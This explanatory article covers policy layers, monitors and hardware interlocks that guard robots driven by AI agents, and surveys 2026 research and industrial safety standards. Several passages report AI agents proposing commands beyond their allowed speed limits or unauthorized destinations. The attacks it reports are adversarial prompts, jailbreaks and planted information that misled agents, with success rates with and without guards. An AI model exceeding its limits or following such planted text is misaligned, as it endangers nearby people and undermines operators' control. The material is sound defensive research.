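# Policy enforcement and independent safety interlocks for AI agents that control physical hardware

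## How an AI agent's instruction becomes physical motion

An AI agent is a system built on a learned model that chooses and issues actions. In 2026 those actions include commands to robot arms, drones and vehicles, and two kinds of protection can prevent such commands from injuring people. A policy layer is software between the agent and the machine that approves, denies or alters each proposed command according to rules, such as a speed limit or a list of permitted destinations. A safety controller is hardware and software, separate from the ordinary control system, that stops hazardous motion regardless of what the commanding software has requested. Safety controllers often work with interlocks, which are devices that prevent hazardous operation unless some physical condition holds. For example, a switch on a machine tool's guard door stops the spindle when the door is opened.

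Factories have relied on safety controllers and interlocks for decades, while policy layers for AI agents are recent. Whether one can substitute for the other depends on what information each has and how quickly it can act. Both of these depend on where it sits in the chain of software and electronics between the agent's instruction and the physical motion.

### Hazards, risk and safe states

Several everyday words have narrower meanings here. Harm means injury to people or damage to property. A hazard is a condition of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a heavy arm swinging through a space people can enter. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers call a machine safe when the remaining risk is acceptable, which never means zero. Security is resistance to people who interfere on purpose, for example by sending forged commands.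 A break-in can create a hazard, but a worn brake can also cause an injury on a machine that has never been hacked.

Control software works from a state estimate, which is the machine's position, speed and surroundings as computed from sensor readings. The estimate can be wrong. For example, when a wheel slips, the software counts distance that the robot never covered.

A safe state is a condition that a machine can reach and hold, and in which it poses an acceptable risk. The safe state depends on the machine. An industrial robot arm in a work cell (a fenced area with a guard door) can usually brake and stand still. A delivery drone in flight has to land first, because it falls if its motors stop. A driverless car can stop almost anywhere, but it is a hazard if it stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

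### From a sentence to a turning wheel

A warehouse worker might type "move to the target pallet" into a chat window connected to a wheeled robot. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. It links a language model to robots that run ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages. The paper reports tests on a small wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. None of these robots moved pallets, but the same steps apply.

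The worker's instruction sets the goal but leaves open which pallet to use, what route to take and how fast to go, and the agent decides much of this. In ROSClaw, the model receives the instruction, a list of the robot's sensors and controls, the speed limits, and any sensor data or camera images it requests. For the warehouse instruction, it would have to work out which pallet the worker means and where that pallet is on the map. It then outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to another program with the numbers filled in. The call might ask Nav2, the ROS 2 navigation software, to bring the robot to a position, or it might set a forward speed and a turning rate directly. Cardenas and colleagues measured a mean model latency of 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn, and tasks of several steps took 6 to 15 turns, so the latency can total tens of seconds. They also gave four models the phrase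 "shake and bake", and each interpreted it differently, so the same robot under the same limits moved in four visibly different ways.

ROSClaw's policy layer, the validator, then checks the call. If the call passes, it is sent to the robot as a command message. In ROSClaw's tests, sending it over the network link added 5 to 10 milliseconds. A navigation goal contains little more than a position and a heading in map coordinates. It doesn't include the word "pallet" or the reason for going there. If the agent picked the coordinates of the neighbouring pallet, the programs further down cannot detect the mistake, because they have no record of which pallet was intended.

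The navigation planner takes the goal, a stored map, the laser scanner's readings and the current state estimate, and computes a path around any obstacles shown in the map or readings. Such planners typically revise the path about once a second and send a new forward speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ tens of times a second.

Next, the motion controller converts those two numbers into wheel speeds. For a robot with two driven wheels a distance $d$ apart, turning left, the sum is short:

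$$v_{\text{left}} = v - \frac{\omega d}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{right}} = v + \frac{\omega d}{2}$$

To move forward at 0.5 metres per second while turning left at 0.4 radians per second, a robot with wheels 0.6 metres apart should run its left wheel at 0.38 metres per second and its right at 0.62. Sensors called encoders measure each wheel's rotation, and the controller corrects any difference from these targets, often a hundred times a second or more.

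The motor drive is the lowest layer. It consists of power electronics that regulate the current in the motor's windings, typically thousands of times a second. The current produces torque, which turns the wheel and moves the robot. The drive works from little more than current and shaft position, so it would apply the same torque if somebody's foot were in front of the wheel.

Other machines use much the same chain, but the final commands differ. A drone's flight controller sets rotor speeds, a car's controllers set steering angle, drive torque and brake pressure, and an arm's controller moves joints instead of wheels. In RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, the control software sends new joint positions 25 times a second and the simulator computes the physics 250 times a second (*On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, 2026).

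### What happens between two looks

Cardenas and colleagues say reactive behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or regulating contact force, needs control loops of under 100 milliseconds, and they leave it to dedicated controllers. The threshold is their untested engineering judgement, but simple arithmetic supports it. At 1 metre per second, the top speed they allowed, their wheeled robot travels 2 metres during a two-second model turn and 10 centimetres during a 100-millisecond loop. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 28 metres and 1.4 metres in the same times. The mechanism that stops the robot in time when a person steps out from behind a rack therefore has to run in a layer below the agent.

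The delay also lets faults in the lower layers continue uncorrected. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, control the simulated RoboDojo arms. The model chose where each gripper should go, and a conventional planner worked out how the arm would get there. Occasionally the planner returned an unstable path, and the arm swept across the table and in front of the camera before the model received another image. This can happen even when the target is sound. They therefore cut off every motion after 20 control steps, about 0.8 seconds, and showed the model the scene again. The cutoff limited how far a bad motion could go but did not make the planner more accurate.

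Waiting can also strain a robot arm. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon reasoned for so long between actions that real arms sometimes stayed stretched out in poses that probably required high torque to resist gravity. Occasionally an arm overheated and the trial ended early. An arm that has stopped to wait is therefore not necessarily in a safe state, because it may be unable to hold its pose.

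### Tool calls, target poses and direct motion

Systems differ greatly in how much of the chain from instruction to motion the learned model handles. An agent that sends a navigation goal leaves the route and all the timing to conventional software. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a network trained to take camera images and an instruction and output the robot's movements directly, without a separate path planner. Many systems place an agent above a VLA. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, that model converses with people, plans multi-step tasks and calls tools, then passes motor execution to a lower-level VLA. Google DeepMind (2026) released it in July alongside a VLA small enough to run on the robot itself.

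In a third arrangement, which became prominent with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no robot-specific training for the task writes numerical targets as text, such as a position and orientation for the gripper or a set of joint angles. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this direct robot control. Conventional software usually still computes the motion between targets.

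The form of a command affects which rules software can enforce on it. "Go to pallet 7" names a destination, which a rule can permit or forbid. A stream of joint positions arriving 25 times a second does not. Software can check whether each position is within reach and each step is within a speed limit, but it would need other information to infer the purpose of the motion.

### How well agents control robots in 2026

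In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected four models to simulated robots through the same harness. A harness is the software that gives a model images and robot readings and turns its replies into motion. They scored the models on the RoboColiseum benchmark.

| Model | Following instructions (%) | Spatial reasoning (%) | General manipulation (%) |
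|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 |

Each model ran once per case, and Argon ran at a lower reasoning setting, so small differences between rows mean little, but the drop from left to right is much larger. Specialised robot policies near the top of the same leaderboard score 63 to 66% on manipulation. The general-purpose models nearly always identify what the instruction refers to but then mishandle the object.

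Their state estimates are also fragile. Huang and colleagues repeated the instruction tasks with the same objects and instructions, but with dropped camera frames, a partly blocked lens and image noise. Sol's score fell from 0.96 to 0.18 and Opus's from 0.97 to 0.76. The models are slow too. On ten of the instruction tasks, Astra needed a mean of 32.5 minutes and 16.7 planning decisions, or about two minutes of total time per decision. That is far slower than ROSClaw's turns, which came from earlier models on simpler tasks.

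Newer tests mostly agree about where the difficulty lies. Du and colleagues had Astra judge each of its own actions on 12 benchmarks, after checking its judgements against 400 human-labelled actions. Failed grasps were the main problem. Choosing the wrong object accounted for only 0.2% of failed actions, but that label applies only where the motion contradicts the agent's stated intention. An agent that said it was going to the wrong pallet and then went there would not be counted. About half of the successful episodes also contained at least one failed action. The agent's ability to try again is encouraging when it is picking up a bowl, but less so when the first failed action could hit somebody.

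Scores on RoboDojo have risen quickly, in good part because of better harnesses. Wang and colleagues raised Astra's score from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100 by changing the software around it, mainly by keeping the full history of the episode, stopping motions early and adding depth information. *ReWeave* (2026) reports 63.4 points and complete success in 58% of trials, but its harness was tuned on the same tasks in different layouts, so the figures are not directly comparable. Its episodes averaged about 35 minutes. These systems still do poorly on harder tests. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three frontier models failed every test task in RoboWorld, a simulated suite. On an easier set, they completed 18 to 35% of tasks with fixed arms and at most 20% with a robot on a moving base, the case closest to the warehouse.

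Google claims much better results for a system trained specifically for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced its newest VLA on 10 November. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, gives Google's figure of 96% success for humanoids assembling car components in Mercedes-Benz factories. It also notes that the model runs on cloud servers, which adds delay. Google's claim comes without independent measurement. Even a very high success rate leaves many errors in continuous use. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calculates that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. It adds that most working robots are still single-purpose industrial machines, so the agents described here are mostly found in laboratories and trials.

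Tests on physical hardware matter most for safety, but there are fewer of them. Leet and colleagues tested nine general-purpose models on a real two-armed robot, using six tasks with 20 trials each and a limit of 40 actions per trial. The best mean score was 48.4%, mostly from partial progress, and the strongest models typically failed by doing something irreversible, such as knocking an object off the table. The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October, but it has room to double only once more on this test. The best rate of work also rose more than fourfold, from 12 to 54 subtasks an hour.

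Other hardware results are mixed. Leet and colleagues cite a team led by Jia, whose Astra agent could write programs to compute its motions and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who started testing Astra on real arms but stopped after 33 recorded trials because it repeatedly commanded unsafe actions and damaged the hardware.

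## What a policy layer decides when it approves a command

Engineers add a policy layer to catch damaging commands, such as those in Zhang and colleagues' trials, before they reach the motors. How far the layer's approval can be trusted depends on what its rules cover, what facts it checks them against, and whether the agent can bypass the check. Computer security researchers were studying that last problem long before language models were connected to robots.

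### The reference monitor

In 1972 James Anderson wrote a planning study on computer security for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different clearances to share one computer. He described a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use a file or device against a record of what that program may use. Each such attempt was a "reference", so he called the concept a reference monitor. The mechanism must run on every attempt and be tamperproof. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, so that they can be sure it works.

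It is hard to guarantee that the check always runs on a robot. By default, any program on a ROS 2 network can publish a velocity message to the wheels, so a layer that checks the agent's tool calls covers only what the agent sends through those tools. An agent that can also run programs on the robot's computer could move the robot without any check. ROS 2 has optional access controls that prevent this, but someone has to enable and configure them.

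Security engineers also separate the policy decision point, which decides whether a request satisfies the rules, from the policy enforcement point, which lets the request through or holds it back. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives an example from outside robotics, the Open Agent Passport, which is a specification from the company APort for agents that make payments or query databases. A hook in the agent's software pauses every tool call while a policy engine compares the call with a signed list of the agent's permissions and limits and returns "allow" or "deny". The median decision took 53 milliseconds, which is short compared with a two-second model turn, but a controller that sends joint positions 25 times a second has only 40 milliseconds for each. A layer this slow can check goals and tool calls, but a faster mechanism has to check the motion itself.

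A correct decision has no effect if the enforcement point isn't in the command's path. Uchibeke offers a proof that no tool call runs without an "allow", but the proof assumes that the agent's software always invokes the hook. Anderson wanted engineers to establish that property, so someone still has to trace the connections on each robot to verify it.

The content of the rules matters at least as much as the mechanism that checks them. In a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers successfully manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. The stricter rules seem to explain more of this difference than the checking mechanism does.

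### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are impossible for any monitor to enforce, however well it is placed. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out the limits in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The monitor he describes watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break the rule. It has a record of the steps so far, but no access to later steps or to what the program would have done in another run.

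Schneider proved that any rule enforceable in this way must be a "safety property". This is a technical term. It means that whenever a run breaks the rule, some finite opening part of the run already settles the matter, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Write $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps, $\tau$ for any continuation and $P(\sigma)$ for "$\sigma$ obeys the rule". Then:

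$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \tau :\; \neg P(\sigma[..i]\,\tau)$$

"Never enter region 4" is a safety property because the violation is final once the robot goes in. "Eventually deliver the package" is not a safety property, because the robot might still deliver no matter how long it has taken, so there is never a step at which the monitor should halt it. Such a monitor also can't enforce "an onlooker cannot tell from the robot's route which patient is ill", because that requires comparing the routes the robot would take for different patients.

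The term "safety property" can mislead people who work with machines, because it means a property of event sequences and has no necessary connection with injury. For example, "never send a message on a Tuesday" is a safety property. "Nobody gets hurt" arguably has the right logical form too, but a monitor could enforce it only if it could recognise the last step before an injury from the events it observes, and prevent the injury by halting. A policy layer, however, mostly observes commands. Halting also achieves less on a machine than in a computer, because an arm that is already swinging needs time and braking torque to stop, even if the policy layer blocks the next command.

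Schneider's monitors can only halt the system. In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that monitors that can also suppress or insert steps enforce a wider class of rules. A policy layer that lowers an excessive speed instead of refusing the command is a monitor of this second kind.

### ROSClaw: a list of permitted interfaces and two speed limits

The validator in ROSClaw is close to the simplest policy layer that is still useful. It runs before every tool call and compares the call with an allowlist, which is a list of the interfaces the agent may use. On the wheeled robot, Cardenas and colleagues allowed velocity commands, navigation goals and sensor readings. They blocked changes to the robot's settings, since an agent that can rewrite settings may not need to break a speed limit. For a velocity command, the validator also checks the forward speed $v$ and the turning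 rate $\omega$:

$$|v| \le 1.0 \text{ m/s}, \qquad |\omega| \le 1.5 \text{ rad/s}$$

If the call fails validation, the validator blocks it and returns the reason so that the model can try something else. It logs the attempt either way. In 19% of failed tasks, a model repeatedly sent the same blocked command, and ROSClaw had no limit on retries.

The two speed limits apply only to velocity commands that the agent sends directly. When the agent sends a navigation goal, the validator checks whether the agent may use the navigation interface, but not how fast the robot will move. Nav2 then chooses the speeds within its own settings.

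Cardenas and colleagues tested the validator with ten adversarial prompts that pushed the agent to exceed its limits, running each prompt ten times per model. No command that the validator blocked reached a robot. On the wheeled robot, the share of prompts that led to at least one blocked proposal was 9% for GPT-5.2, 14% for Claude Opus 4.6, 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% for Llama 4 Maverick. Proposed speeds above the wheeled robot's limit typically exceeded it by 22% to 57%. On the humanoid, where an agent has more ways to break the rules, the highest rate of blocked proposals was 54%, from a smaller sample.

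The percentages show how often the layer had to intervene with each model, and the spread is a good reason not to rely on a model to stay within the limits by itself. The rate also depended on whether the model was given the numerical limits. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 9% to 12% when the researchers removed them from its instructions. In ROSA, an older framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it rose from 14% to 22%.

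The perfect interception rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted a proposal as out of policy when the validator blocked it. Any command the validator wrongly approved would have been left out of the count. The result does confirm that blocked commands are not executed, but an independent check of the approved commands would have been a harder test.

Cardenas and colleagues call the limits "enforced invariants, not formal safety certificates", and they leave it to other layers to prevent collisions and restrict where the robot may go. An optional check blocks forward motion when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 35 centimetres.

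### RoboGuard: rules that depend on the surroundings

A fixed limit cannot express a rule such as "do not harm people", because whether a trip to region 4 is harmful depends on what is in region 4. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that uses a second language model to relate such rules to the robot's surroundings. This model receives the designer's general rules, a description of what the robot can do and a map of the regions and objects that the robot has found so far. It never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot prompt it directly.

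The shielded model reasons through each rule and writes the result in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step". Suppose that one of the rules is to avoid hazardous areas and that the map shows a chemical spill in region 4. The model might write:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 4})$$

RoboGuard joins the statements for all the rules with "and" to form one specification, $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. Standard software converts the specification into an automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. RoboGuard then runs the agent's plan through the automaton one action at a time. If the plan is "go to region 2, go to region 4, inspect the shelf", the automaton stays in an accepting state after region 2 and moves to a rejecting state at region 4. RoboGuard then discards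 the plan and substitutes behaviour that satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead unchanged.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output plan satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ whatever plan the agent proposes. The theorem covers only the second half of the process. If the shielded model overlooks a hazard, $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ will omit it, and the automaton will correctly approve a plan that drives into it. The researchers acknowledge that safety depends on how well the inferred specification matches what the designer meant.

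They measured how often that match fails. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, and ran them in three kinds of simulated environments. They gave RoboGuard three rules, about privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the shielded model.

| Condition | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard (%) | With RoboGuard (%) |
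|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Strongest attack prepared in advance | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| Attack tuned against RoboGuard, with access to its internal state | not tested | 5.2 |

RoboGuard also let the agent complete all ten harmless tasks. In tests with 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, the prepared attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. The researchers attribute the better result on hardware to easier scenes.

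These are large reductions, and the remaining failures all occurred because the shielded model wrote an incomplete specification, for instance when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. The automaton enforced every specification it received. In tests in the office building, turning off the shielded model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%, and making its output more random as well raised it to 25.7%. The layer's decision relies on both the automaton, which is small enough to verify by Anderson's standard, and GPT-4o, which isn't.

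RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, which Ravichandran and colleagues list as a requirement. When they asked the real robot to find and hit a person, the map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard imposed no restriction and let the robot explore. Once the robot had mapped a person, RoboGuard added a rule against driving into them. This is the intended behaviour, but it means a person is protected only once they are on the map, which may be some time after they enter the room. Ravichandran and colleagues also note that temporal logic may be the wrong language when safety depends on the machine's dynamics.

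### AuthGuard-R: checking the command against a signed mission

Neither ROSClaw's limits nor RoboGuard's rules include a record of the job the user asked for. A warehouse robot could satisfy both while driving to the wrong pallet, if it kept to a modest speed and avoided every hazard. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) treats this as a problem of authorization, meaning permission from whoever has the right to give it. An action can be safe or authorized without being both. Its example is a hospital robot that has to take a medicine package to Nurse Station 101 but is misled by a printed notice and takes it to Station 103.

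AuthGuard-R first turns the operator's request into a structured mission that specifies the robot, the actions it may take, the objects and regions involved, numerical limits and an expiry time. A language model may help draft the mission, but the operator must confirm it and sign it with a cryptographic key. The agent may then propose any action, and a deterministic program called the authorization gate checks each proposal. The gate verifies the signature, confirms that the mission is still valid and belongs to this robot, and tests whether the action $a$ is in $\Pi_M(s,t)$, the set of actions that mission $M$ permits in state $s$ at time $t$.

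A separate gate checks physical safety. The robot acts only if both agree:

$$\text{execute}(s,a,t) = G_{\text{authorization}}(s,a,t) \wedge G_{\text{safety}}(s,a)$$

The gate also uses labels that show where each piece of information came from. Text from the camera may inform the agent's plan but cannot change the destination. Only a newly signed mission can do that, so if Station 101 really is closed, the operator has to issue one.

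Chepuri and Srivastava prove that anyone who gets an unauthorized action past the gate must have forged a signature or found two missions with the same digital fingerprint. Both are computationally infeasible with current methods. The proof assumes that the gate's code is correct and its record of each action is faithful, and the researchers add that it "does not prove that the signed mission is sensible".

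The researchers tested the policy gate with two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, in 240 trials in which planted information contradicted the mission. Haiku proposed an unauthorized action in 23 of its 120 trials and Qwen in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109. However, the gate is deterministic and always gives the same answer to the same action in the same state, so repeating a scenario ten times shows how the model varies but adds little evidence about the gate. The variety of violations matters more, and the evidence there is decent but limited. In a separate set, the researchers wrote 11 unauthorized but physically harmless actions by hand, covering nine kinds of violation. The safety gate alone allowed all 11, as intended. The two gates together blocked all 11 and still allowed seven legitimate actions.

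One early mistake is more instructive than the perfect score. The researchers meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out of the mission, so the gate approved the agent's proposal to return. When they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. They call the evaluation preliminary. The gate has so far judged only symbolic descriptions of actions, with no simulator or robot attached.

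### Checks that continue while the robot moves

A navigation goal can take minutes to complete, and much can change in that time. ROS 2 calls such long operations "actions". One program sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. Each action uses five communication channels, and a monitor that watched each channel separately could not match progress reports to goals.

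*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) presents a monitor that follows each goal from request to result. A program called the oracle decides whether each event satisfies the rules, and the monitor enforces the verdict. The Open Agent Passport divides the work in the same way.

The monitor can reject a goal before the robot's software accepts it, but it has to send an explicit rejection, or the program that made the request will wait indefinitely for an answer. Once the software has accepted the goal, the monitor has to request cancellation, because withholding progress reports would leave the requesting program uninformed while the robot continued. The robot's navigation or arm software still has to act on the cancellation request and stop the motion.

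The demonstration used a simulated wheeled base with an arm on top. Separate programs control the two, and neither has the full picture of what the other is doing. Paltrinieri and Ferrando therefore wrote rules that span both, among them:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{navigation requested} \Rightarrow \text{arm folded or in carrying position})$$
$$\mathbf{G}(\text{gripper opening requested} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{navigation active})$$

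In one scenario, the robot had carried a box two metres of a five-metre journey when a request arrived to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper shut and continued to its destination. This works only because the monitor tracks whether an earlier goal is still running, which a check of one command at a time would miss. The monitor can also cancel a running goal, but both scenarios tested only the rejection of new ones, so they don't show whether it is useful for stopping a robot mid-journey.

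Monitoring also takes time. In a benchmark of very short computing tasks, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it. The monitor typically added about 5 to 17 milliseconds per task, which is negligible for a drive that lasts minutes. But the benchmark ran tasks one after another, and its oracle approved everything without evaluating any rules. A robot with many goals in progress could wait longer because the monitor sends queries to the oracle one at a time.

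*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller design called runtime governance. The policy layer checks whether the agent may use a capability such as grasping, then whether the request satisfies the rules for the current setting. It can allow, deny or alter the request, or refer it to a person. For instance, it might allow a grasp near people but reduce its force and speed. While the robot moves, a component called the watcher checks for violations such as excessive force or a person coming too close. A recovery component can then pause the robot, retry the action or return the robot to an earlier safe state.

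The design was compared with simplified versions of earlier designs in 1,000 simulated trials per method and task. The baseline in this table imitates RoboGuard's two stages and checks requests only before they start.

| Measure | Check before execution only (%) | Full runtime governance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions intercepted | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Violations detected during motion | 0 | 61.3 |
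| Violations after which unsafe motion continued | 100 | 22.2 |
| Successful recoveries from failure | 38.3 | 90.7 |

The first row suggests that monitoring during motion adds nothing to the initial check, as one would expect. The baseline scores zero in the second row because it has no watcher. The 61.3% depends on probabilities that Qin and colleagues chose. Their simulated watcher detects each violation at random, with a probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the operating setting (60% on average), and doesn't analyse camera images or force readings. When they varied the probability from zero to one, the detection rate rose from 0% to 96.4%. The experiment shows what a watcher of a given sensitivity would contribute to this design, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built one that sensitive.

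The most worrying figure at first sight is that the watcher detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. The researchers had set this check to respond only where the sensitivity exceeded 70%, which was one setting in four. A 90% detection rate in a quarter of the trials would give 22.5% overall, so the low figure comes mostly from not responding to people in the other three settings. The researchers describe this as a calibration problem. It would be a serious one in a real building, because somebody would have to know in advance where people might appear.

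Qin and colleagues also show that a policy layer can check every request and still approve some that it should reject. They audited their logs and found that no request had reached the simulated robot without passing the checks, so the layer met Anderson's requirement that it run every time. Yet in 1,000 trials it approved 17 of the 507 unauthorized requests, for example when the rules did not properly reflect the robot's working environment.

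### What an approval certifies

All of these layers compare a description of a command with a description of the world. Let $\hat{c}$ be the command as the policy layer represents it, $\hat{s}$ the state estimate and $\Pi(\hat{s},t)$ the set of commands that the rules permit in that state at time $t$. An approval certifies that

$$\hat{c} \in \Pi(\hat{s}, t)$$

and what this amounts to in practice differs from one design to the next.

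| Design | What an approval means | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | The agent may use this interface, and any speed it set directly is within the limits | That the limits suit the surroundings, and that other layers prevent collisions |
| RoboGuard | The plan satisfies the specification that the shielded model wrote | That the specification is complete and the map accurate |
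| AuthGuard-R (authorization gate) | The action lies within a mission that the operator signed | That the mission is well written and the action does what its description says |
| ROSMonitoring | The event satisfies the rules, given the goals already in progress | That the oracle receives every relevant event |
| Runtime governance | The request satisfies the rules for the current setting, possibly after alteration | That the setting is the right one, and that the watcher notices later changes |

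If the rule is "never enter the cold store" and every command to the wheels must pass through the policy layer, a persuasive prompt cannot get that destination approved. A log of approvals also lets investigators establish what the agent proposed and which rule allowed it. But Uchibeke lists permitted actions with unintended side effects among the things such a layer does not defend against, and with robots those side effects can be physical.

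When the policy layer approves the warehouse robot's trip to pallet 7, it may have checked that the pallet is on the operator's list and that the mission hasn't expired. It doesn't check the distance to the nearest person unless somebody has written a rule that uses that distance. Even then, it tests the rule against a sensor reading taken before the robot starts to move.

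## What a safety controller and an interlock do

A safety controller takes readings while the machine moves and acts on the power to the motors instead of on commands. It carries out safety functions, each of which has a sensor that detects a condition, logic that decides whether the condition calls for protection, and an actuator, often called the final element, that changes what the machine can physically do. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, defines a safety function by its purpose, which is to reduce the risk from one particular hazard to an acceptable level. If any part of the function fails dangerously, the function no longer protects anyone.

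### From an open door to a motor without torque

Suppose a robot arm works in a fenced cell with one door. The safety function is "when the door opens, stop the arm". A technician opens the door when the arm is halfway through a motion and the agent has already sent the next command.

The door operates a switch with two separate contacts. While the door is shut, both contacts are closed and each passes a small current to the safety controller. Opening the door opens both contacts. In many switches, the door's movement mechanically forces a contact apart, even if it has welded shut.

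The safety controller compares the two signals and stops the machine if either disappears. If only one disappears, a contact or wire must be faulty, so the controller also blocks any restart until someone repairs it.

The safety controller stops the arm by switching off two enabling signals to the motor drive, which puts the drive into safe torque off (STO). A robot's motor turns only while transistors in the drive switch current through its windings in a rotating pattern. STO blocks the pulses that operate those transistors, using circuits that the drive's ordinary software cannot override. The drive may still receive and even store the agent's next command, but the motor cannot produce the torque to carry it out.

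Closing the door doesn't restart the arm. Somebody has to press a reset button outside the cell, after checking that nobody is still inside.

A software stop message depends on the robot's ordinary software. On a ROS 2 robot, for example, a program might stop the wheels by publishing a velocity of zero. The robot stops only if the network delivers the message, the motion controller is running and acts on it, and no other program publishes a new velocity a moment later. The cancellation requests in Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor have the same dependence. Safe torque off (STO) works even if the robot's ordinary software has crashed or is still commanding full speed.

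Many safety controllers send their signals over the same network cables as ordinary data, rather than over dedicated wires. Hauke and colleagues explain that safety protocols are designed for a network that may lose, repeat, delay, reorder or corrupt any message. Each message carries extra data, such as a sequence number and a time stamp, so that the receiver can detect these faults. If no valid message arrives in time, the receiver stops the machine.

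### Mechanical, electrical and programmable interlocks

The door switch, the logic and STO together form an interlock, because they prevent the arm from moving unless the door is closed. Engineers can also build interlocks with much less electronics, or none.

In a mechanical interlock, the shape of the parts makes a dangerous combination of states impossible. One common type uses a single key for a power switch and a gate. The key comes out of the switch only when the power is off, so nobody can open the gate while the power is on. Hauke and colleagues describe a paper-cutting guillotine whose knife is mechanically coupled to the bar that clamps the paper. The coupling protects the operator from the knife when the knife is at rest, so this hazard needs no safety function.

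An electrical interlock uses switches and relays. A door switch might be wired into the circuit that holds a contactor closed. A contactor is a heavy-duty relay that connects the motor to its power supply. Opening the door breaks that circuit, so the contactor opens and the motor loses power without any software involved.

A programmable interlock runs in a safety controller that can combine many conditions. It might allow the arm to move when the door is closed, or when the door is open but a technician has selected a slow setup mode. Extra conditions require more software, which creates more chances for mistakes. Hauke and colleagues cite an estimate of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software. These numbers are old and rough, but they help explain why engineers restrict how people write safety programs. *Machine safety*, a university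 course text (Lundteigen, 2026), recommends building these programs from certified blocks that programmers can configure only within set rules.

In Paltrinieri and Ferrando's demonstration, a rule kept a robot's gripper shut while its base was driving. The rule has the logical form of an interlock, but it ran as ordinary software and could block only requests that passed through the monitor. A short circuit in the gripper's drive could still have opened the gripper.

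Some machines take several seconds to stop, long enough for a person to open the door and reach a part that is still moving. On these machines, a bolt keeps the door locked until the safety controller confirms that the motion has stopped.

### Emergency stops and stop categories

An emergency stop is a safety function that a person triggers, usually with a red button. Hauke and colleagues class it as a complementary measure, because it helps only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button in time. It is a backup for when a guard fails or somebody disables the guard, so it cannot replace one. The EU's Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces on 20 January 2027, requires machines to have at least one emergency stop. According to Lundteigen, the stop must also take priority over the selected operating mode. A stop icon in an agent's chat window doesn't meet this requirement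 if it only sends an ordinary message.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Each has a matching function in modern motor drives.

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motor loses power at once and coasts, unless a mechanical brake stops it | Safe torque off (STO) |
| 1 | The drive brakes the motor and then removes power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
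| 2 | The drive brakes the motor and keeps the power on to hold it still | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, but a fast, heavy arm can travel further when it coasts than when its motors brake it. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake and then applies safe torque off (STO). Safe stop 1 (SS1), the drive function that performs this sequence, can either monitor the deceleration or simply wait for a fixed time before applying STO. The fixed-time version gives weaker protection if the braking fails, because the motor may keep running until the time is up.

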